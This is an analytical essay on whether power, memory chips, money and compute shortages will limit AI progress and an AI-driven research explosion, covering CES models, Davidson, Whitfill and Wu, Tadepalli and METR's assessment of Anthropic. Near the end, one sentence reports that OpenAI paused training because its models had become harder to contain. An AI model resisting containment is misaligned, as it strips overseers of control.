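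Data centres could also work within the grid's limits by using less power at the busiest hours. Researchers at Duke University calculated in 2025 that the American grid could meet more than 100 gigawatts of extra demand if large users cut back when it was under strain. This is consistent with the figures for dependable capacity, because the grid is short of power mainly at peak hours. But PJM's independent market monitor called flexible data centres a "regulatory fiction". Companies with billions of dollars of chips have good reason to keep them running, and so far only small projects have tested whether they would agree to turn them down.

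An essay from December 2025, listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, argues that power is less of a bottleneck in America than people think. The main evidence for that view is how much companies have built. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record power capacity of a single AI data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is 2.3-fold growth a year. All AI data centres combined could draw about 30 gigawatts by the end of 2025, roughly New York State's peak demand.

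Each year, chips also do about 40 per cent more work for the same power. At these two rates, computing power at the largest site would grow about 3.2-fold a year, which is slower than the recent growth of the largest training runs. The analysis runs to 2028, so some of the data centres it covers are presumably unfinished.

### The delays of autumn 2026

By October 2026, investors were worrying about how many planned data centres would open on time. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) cites a market research firm's finding that developers had not started building half of the large projects announced for the year. Morgan Stanley warned that there were "more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them", and forecast that American developers would be short of about a third of the electricity they would need through 2028 to run the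 chips it expected them to buy.

There were many causes besides power stations. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) lists shortages of workers and gas turbines, slow permits and local opposition. In New Mexico, regulators blocked a gas pipeline meant to supply Oracle's Project Jupiter, and Oracle gave formal notice that events beyond its control might delay the project. Almost half of planned American capacity belonged to companies that had never built a data centre, according to Bryant. Top electricians were earning $750,000 a year.

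Goldman Sachs estimated that developers might complete only half of the planned capacity in the near term. Capacity could still grow quickly at that rate. Suppose the world has 30 gigawatts of AI data centres and companies announce another 60 for the next two years. If they build only half of that, capacity still doubles. Companies also have reasons to announce more than they expect to finish, such as attracting investors or claiming a place in a queue for power. In April 2026, Stargate's American sites had 0.3 gigawatts running, out of more than 9 planned by 2029.

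Morgan Stanley's estimate is harder to dismiss because it compares power with expected chip sales rather than with announcements. But even with a shortfall of a third, developers could run two-thirds of the new chips. They could also replace old chips in existing data centres with newer ones that do much more with the same electricity, though Bryant notes that this would force companies to spend even more on chips.

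The claim that a shortage of electricity will slow the growth of American computing power is "open". It is the best supported of the current claims about physical limits on AI, because the waiting lists are long and some companies have had chips they couldn't run. But the size of the largest site has kept rising quickly, and companies with enough money have found other sources of power. If the yearly growth of capacity in use fell while chips sat in warehouses, that would be strong evidence for the claim.

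The effect on AI itself would probably be smaller. A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs so little power that a company short of electricity could still train a leading model, although it might have to limit how much computing its customers or researchers use. Epoch AI similarly forecasts that longer construction times would slow the growth of a company's total stock of computing, but that training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another year or two if the company gave them a larger share of that stock.

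### Memory chips and money

Computer memory has also become scarce. To produce each new piece of text, a language model has to read its parameters from memory, so a fast processor sits idle if the memory is slow. AI chips therefore use stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make in large quantities. SK Hynix had sold its entire 2026 output by late 2025, and prices for ordinary memory rose steeply as manufacturers moved production to memory for AI. The Week describes AI companies spending billions to secure supplies. So far the shortage has hurt makers of phones and personal computers more than AI companies, which can outbid them. New memory factories take several years to build, so a claim that memory will limit AI before 2028 is plausible but "open". If Morgan Stanley is right that there are more chips than places to put them, memory is not currently the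 tightest limit.

Money could become a limit more suddenly than computing power or electricity. Goldman Sachs expected the largest technology companies to raise their spending from about $400 billion in 2025 to more than $500 billion in 2026, according to Latitude Media. Epoch AI argues that investors will not pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once, because they would lose too much if it failed. Sam Altman's reported attempt to raise $7 trillion in early 2024 met with disbelief. Investors are more likely to pay for a tenfold expansion, see what it earns and then decide again, and each round takes longer as the projects grow. Bryant reports that borrowing costs are rising and lenders are becoming choosier. Shares in Fermi, a company planning a huge power and data-centre site in Texas, fell 34 per cent in one day when a prospective tenant cancelled a $150 million deal. Companies can wait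 for turbines, but a loss of confidence could halt many projects at once, including ones that have already secured power and chips. Whether that happens depends partly on whether AI keeps improving, so a sceptic who predicts a shortage of money has to explain why investors would lose interest.

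## Does one scarce input cap AI research? Models and measurements

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine more intelligent than any person would design better machines, which would then design even better ones. Modern versions usually focus on software. If AI systems could do AI research, their discoveries might speed up further research enough to keep progress accelerating even if nobody built more chips.

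The main bottleneck argument against this forecast is that researchers have to test their ideas, mostly by training models, and that takes computing power. If a company gained a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of them might end up waiting for a chip. The argument's strength depends on how far better thinking can make up for missing experiments. Economists have tried to model this and, more recently, to measure it.

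### The slowest task

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out the general idea in 2017. They treated the economy as a long list of tasks, all necessary. When machines take over some tasks, those become cheap, and a growing share of spending goes to whatever people still have to do. Growth then depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". William Baumol had noticed this shift in spending in the 1960s with live music. A string quartet takes as many players as it did in Mozart's day, so concerts become more expensive compared with factory goods.

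*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) calls bottleneck tasks weak links. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American output, and Jones estimates that an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2 per cent richer.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fitted a model of this kind to American history. They found that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers', so automation helps mainly by moving tasks from people to machines that keep improving. According to the essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), they project that output would be 4 per cent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

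Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that Jones expects AI's capabilities to keep growing very fast, but has doubts about how soon that will change the whole economy. He also thinks weak links could make AI's dangers arrive sooner, because someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software to attack the financial system. His forecasts about the economy are "open", like those of Narayanan and Kapoor.

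The philosopher David Thorstad applied similar reasoning to AI in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). Bottlenecks are one of several reasons he gives for doubting that self-improving AI would quickly become far more intelligent than people. If progress requires many components to improve together, the slowest to improve limits overall progress. Anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion therefore has to explain how researchers would overcome every obstacle, because a single lasting one would be enough to prevent it.

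Thorstad is right about which side has more to prove. But a process can be fast even though it always has a slowest component. Chipmakers faced one obstacle after another for fifty years, yet the number of transistors on the largest processors grew more than 10-million-fold. To show that AI research would stay slow, a sceptic has to say how much the slowest component limits the rest.

### How much a shortage matters

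Economists often describe this with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [aL^ρ + (1 − a)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

For AI research, Y is the pace of progress, L is research labour (human or AI), K is computing power, and *a* is the weight on labour. Y, L and K all start at 1. ρ (rho) measures how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. If ρ is 1, they are perfect substitutes. If ρ is below zero, both are needed, and adding only one eventually stops helping.

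If K stays at 1 and L grows without limit, a negative ρ makes L^ρ shrink towards zero, and Y approaches a ceiling of (1 − *a*)^(1/ρ). With *a* at 0.5 and ρ at −0.5, that ceiling is 0.5^(−2), or 4. Research could then go at most four times as fast as today, however many researchers a company added and however clever they were.

| ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
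|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | None |

Brooks's limit on programming tools, 1/(1 − *f*), is a special case of this ceiling, with ρ = −1 and *f* as the weight on the accidental tasks. The same formula with a weight of 2 per cent gives Jones's figure for software, 1/(1 − 0.02), or about 1.02.

In every row of the table, computing is scarce and research cannot do without it, yet the ceiling ranges from 2 to 32 times today's pace, and at ρ = 0 there is no ceiling. At 32 times today's pace, a year's progress would take about eleven days. The scarcity of computing is therefore not enough to show that an explosion would fizzle out. The sceptic also needs an estimate of ρ, or some other reason to think that the ceiling is low.

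Early evidence will not settle the matter, because the rows differ little at first. Ten times as much labour speeds up research by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2, depending on the row, and ordinary measurement error could hide that difference. The ceiling limits how fast research proceeds, not how far it can eventually go, although a capped pace would gradually slow if ideas became harder to find.

### Davidson's case for a high ceiling

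Researchers at Epoch AI based their argument on manufacturing, where one estimate for the United States implies a ρ of about −0.4 and so a ceiling of about 6. Estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that these figures are a poor guide to AI research.

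Economists usually estimate ρ from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also describe what happens when a firm hires more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Most of them cover only short periods. Over longer periods ρ tends to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms need time to find methods that suit their new mix of inputs, as factory owners did with electric motors. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganize their work in days or weeks.

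Davidson also argues that research needs experiments, which are not the same as computing. If better methods halve the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can run twice as many such experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and that these grow as fast as the models do. Davidson answers that the world could run fewer and fewer of these large experiments over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. If large experiments were the bottleneck, he argues, improvements in methods should have slowed, but they did not.

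Davidson estimates ρ largely by working backwards from how much he thinks unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up progress using today's chips. He thinks the speed-up would surely be more than tenfold, because they would design better experiments, stop failures early and learn more from small tests. He therefore rules out a ρ below about −0.3 and considers −0.2 to 0 most likely. But this assumes much of what the sceptic disputes, since nobody has observed such researchers, and Davidson concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling on the speed-up. He puts the chance of a software explosion at 10 to 40 per cent, defining it as a gain equivalent to 100,000 times more training compute, within a year and without extra hardware.

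In the comments, readers also objected to the economists' estimates on the grounds that AI companies had already changed their ratio of computing to researchers by orders of magnitude without progress coming to a hard stop. But prices changed too. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so companies would have bought more of it for each researcher even if the two were poor substitutes. The ratio of computing to researchers also rose, whereas in an explosion it would fall, because labour would become abundant and computing would not. To learn about ρ from this history, one has to compare the change in the ratio with the change in prices.

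### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made that comparison for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. If researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of computing, a company that minimizes its costs will multiply its computing per researcher by 2^σ. That factor is 1.4 if σ is 0.5 and 6 if σ is 2.58.

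Their first estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes ρ about 0.61 and means that there is no ceiling. For the second, they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and measured computing by how many such experiments it could run. This gave a σ of −0.10. The model does not allow a value below zero, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. The same data therefore support both extremes, depending on what counts as an experiment.

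The data are also thin, with only 27 observations, one per company per year, and many of the salaries come from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing each company spent on research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company spent on training. An error in that fraction would matter little if the true fraction had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. When they calculated the price of computing differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is just low enough to imply a ceiling.

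Whitfill and Wu returned to the question a year later with seven co-authors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the earlier findings inconclusive and offers no better figure. It cites an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs, a very different split from the one Whitfill and Wu had assumed.

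Davidson's point about large experiments counts against a σ of zero. If progress had depended completely on large experiments, it should have slowed as they became rarer, however many people the companies hired. This point is weaker evidence against a moderately negative ρ, because more researchers could then have made up for part of the loss.

An AI company could settle much of this by experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving randomly chosen teams more staff or more computing power and comparing their results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. No company has published results from either.

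### When people do fewer and fewer of the tasks

The formula keeps the weight *a* fixed, but AI keeps taking over more of the work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adapts the task model of Aghion, Jones and Jones to allow for this. Suppose AI can do a share α of research tasks, and people concentrate on the rest. With unlimited AI labour, research can then go at most

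(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times as fast as people could manage alone. Tadepalli takes σ to be 0.61, a value from an existing model of AI and growth. The ceiling is then about 6 if AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370 if it can do nine-tenths. A weak link that people handle today limits research only until AI can handle it too.

But an explosion also requires AI to become more efficient, so that the same chips do the work of more researchers. If the number of chips is fixed, AI has less computing power for each task as it takes on more tasks. Each doubling of the total research done so far has to more than double both the ceiling and the amount of AI labour the chips supply. On Tadepalli's central estimates, each doubling raises the ceiling about elevenfold but AI labour only 2.1-fold, which is barely enough.

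Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. The ranges for the inputs only span the published estimates, so this figure is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 per cent of the draws, which is a more robust result. In this model, the number of AI researchers that the chips can run is therefore more likely to be the limit than the tasks AI cannot do.

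The model leaves out the computing power that experiments require, as Tadepalli acknowledges, so it doesn't test the argument Davidson was answering. Including experiments would probably reduce the share of draws that end in an explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues used published capability scores to analyse the feedback loop. On Epoch AI's index, making training about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points. They also assume that efficiency grows in proportion to research effort, as it seems to have done in the past. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, those 6.5 points must raise research effort by the same factor of 2.7, or about 15 per cent per point.

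The best Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI was making them about four times as productive. Taken at face value, these figures imply that each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, so the true gain was probably lower. But they expect the gain per point to rise as models improve, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

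### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These calculations rely on public data, but METR has seen some of the private data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined staff surveys, headcounts, training compute, and test scores for released and unreleased models. METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

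METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures, which come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

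Including models from all developers reduced the figure to 1.4. According to METR, this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the acceleration is a measurement error. The tests also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, so progress in messier work may have sped up less.

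METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI itself caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps about 80 per cent, but thought other causes had played a larger part in late 2025. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears most directly on the sceptics' case.

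METR could at least disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it had no evident reason to exaggerate. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. In the filing for its share offering, the company said that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. The doubling is therefore reasonably well supported, though only for one company and mostly for one kind of task. The 80 per cent figure has much weaker support.

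### How much of the acceleration came from AI

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have more than doubled researchers' speed. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. Capabilities depend on both training compute and better methods. If growth in training compute has not sped up, methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
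2. Better methods in turn require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and ρ is 0, the pace rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must be getting four to nine times as much done.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as without AI.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold, close to Cotra's result. But such self-reports can be badly wrong, as METR's first trial of coding tools showed.

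Tadepalli's *R&amp;D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) questions the assumption that computing for experiments stayed on its old path. If AI makes researchers more productive, each experiment becomes more worth running, so Anthropic would have had a strong reason to buy more computing for research. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but that is a different quantity. Tadepalli uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

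progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

This is close to the formula with ρ = 0. If labour grows tenfold and research computing stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 10^0.55, or about 3.5. If computing also grows tenfold, progress speeds up tenfold. Measured by their exponents, labour accounts for 55 per cent of that gain and computing for 45. Applying that split to the 80 per cent that METR attributed to AI reduces AI's contribution as labour to 44 per cent, less than half.

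Extra computing would also lower Cotra's estimate of how much AI helps each researcher. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the pace through labour alone takes 3.5 times as much labour, but only twice as much if computing also doubles. Greenblatt had already doubted the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour.

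Tadepalli's result depends on how easily Anthropic could obtain the extra computing. Chips and electricity were scarce in 2026, and the company had to divide what it had among research, training and customers. If computing for research grew more slowly than the researchers' productivity, labour contributed more than the result suggests. Anthropic has not published the figures needed to check this.

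METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra computing only because AI had made its researchers so productive, neither gain would have happened without AI, and one could reasonably credit AI with both. Tadepalli's split is more useful for predicting what would happen if a government limited computing for research. It implies that a limit would remove much of the acceleration, which is why Tadepalli thinks the result favours such rules. Kaplan's description of compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research is consistent with a limit having that effect.

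This evidence doesn't determine ρ. Suppose Cotra is right that labour has in effect grown tenfold and that methods are improving two to three times as fast. For a tenfold increase in labour, the table gives speedups of 2.3 if ρ is −0.5, 2.8 if it is −0.2 and 3.2 if it is 0, so all three values are roughly consistent with the evidence. If computing for research grew too, values of ρ below −0.5 would also fit. The comparison is also partly circular, because Cotra assumed a ρ of 0 to get the tenfold figure.

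The claim that a shortage of compute will cap AI research is therefore "open". A strict version, in which research could not speed up much without faster growth in training compute, already looks wrong for Anthropic. A version that caps the speedup at 4 or even 10 times is compatible with everything METR published. The clearest test would be a period in which AI kept getting better at research while a company's compute for experiments stayed flat.

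### Multiplying many bottlenecks

Thorstad's argument needs only one lasting obstacle. Other sceptics list many obstacles and multiply the chances of overcoming each. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did this and estimated a 0.4 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2043. If each of ten steps has a 60 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing all ten is 0.6^10, or 0.6 per cent.

The multiplication is correct only if each figure is the chance of success given that all the earlier steps have succeeded, because success at one step is often evidence about the next. Suppose AI research is equally likely to be easy or hard in general. If it is easy, each of ten steps has a 95 per cent chance of success, and if it is hard, each has a 25 per cent chance. Judged on its own, each step has a 60 per cent chance. But the chance that all ten succeed is half of 0.95^10 plus half of 0.25^10, or about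 30 per cent, which is fifty times the result of multiplying ten 60 per cent chances together.

A forecaster who conditioned properly in this example would give the first step 60 per cent, the second 80 and the third 90, because each success makes it more likely that the research is easy. If a forecaster's later figures are no higher than the earlier ones, the forecaster may not have updated, though the figures could still be right.

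Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the probability of inventing the necessary algorithms at 60 per cent. They then gave 40 per cent to AI that learns faster than people, 16 per cent to running it cheaply, 60 per cent to capable robots and 46 per cent to enough chips and power. The other five conditions are that regulation, caution about AI, war, pandemics and economic depression do not derail the work, and their combined probability is about 38 per cent.

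The result depends heavily on how much the first step helps with the next four. Suppose AI good enough to meet the first condition also did much of the research on the others, raising their chances to, for illustration, 80, 60, 80 and 70 per cent. The combined probability would then rise from 0.4 to 6 per cent. METR's findings make such help more credible than it was in 2023. Even specialists underestimated it. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 per cent this year.

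Success at one step can also make a later one harder. Governments are more likely to restrict AI if it is advancing quickly, and OpenAI paused training in 2026 because its models had become more capable and harder to contain. Someone who raises the figures for the technical steps should probably lower the figure for getting past regulation.

Multiplying probabilities also treats every condition as all or nothing, so a near miss counts as complete failure. An AI system that cost $30 an hour would exceed Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's $25 limit, although it would still be cheaper than most American engineers. In the formula with a ρ of −0.2, a shortage slows progress without stopping it.
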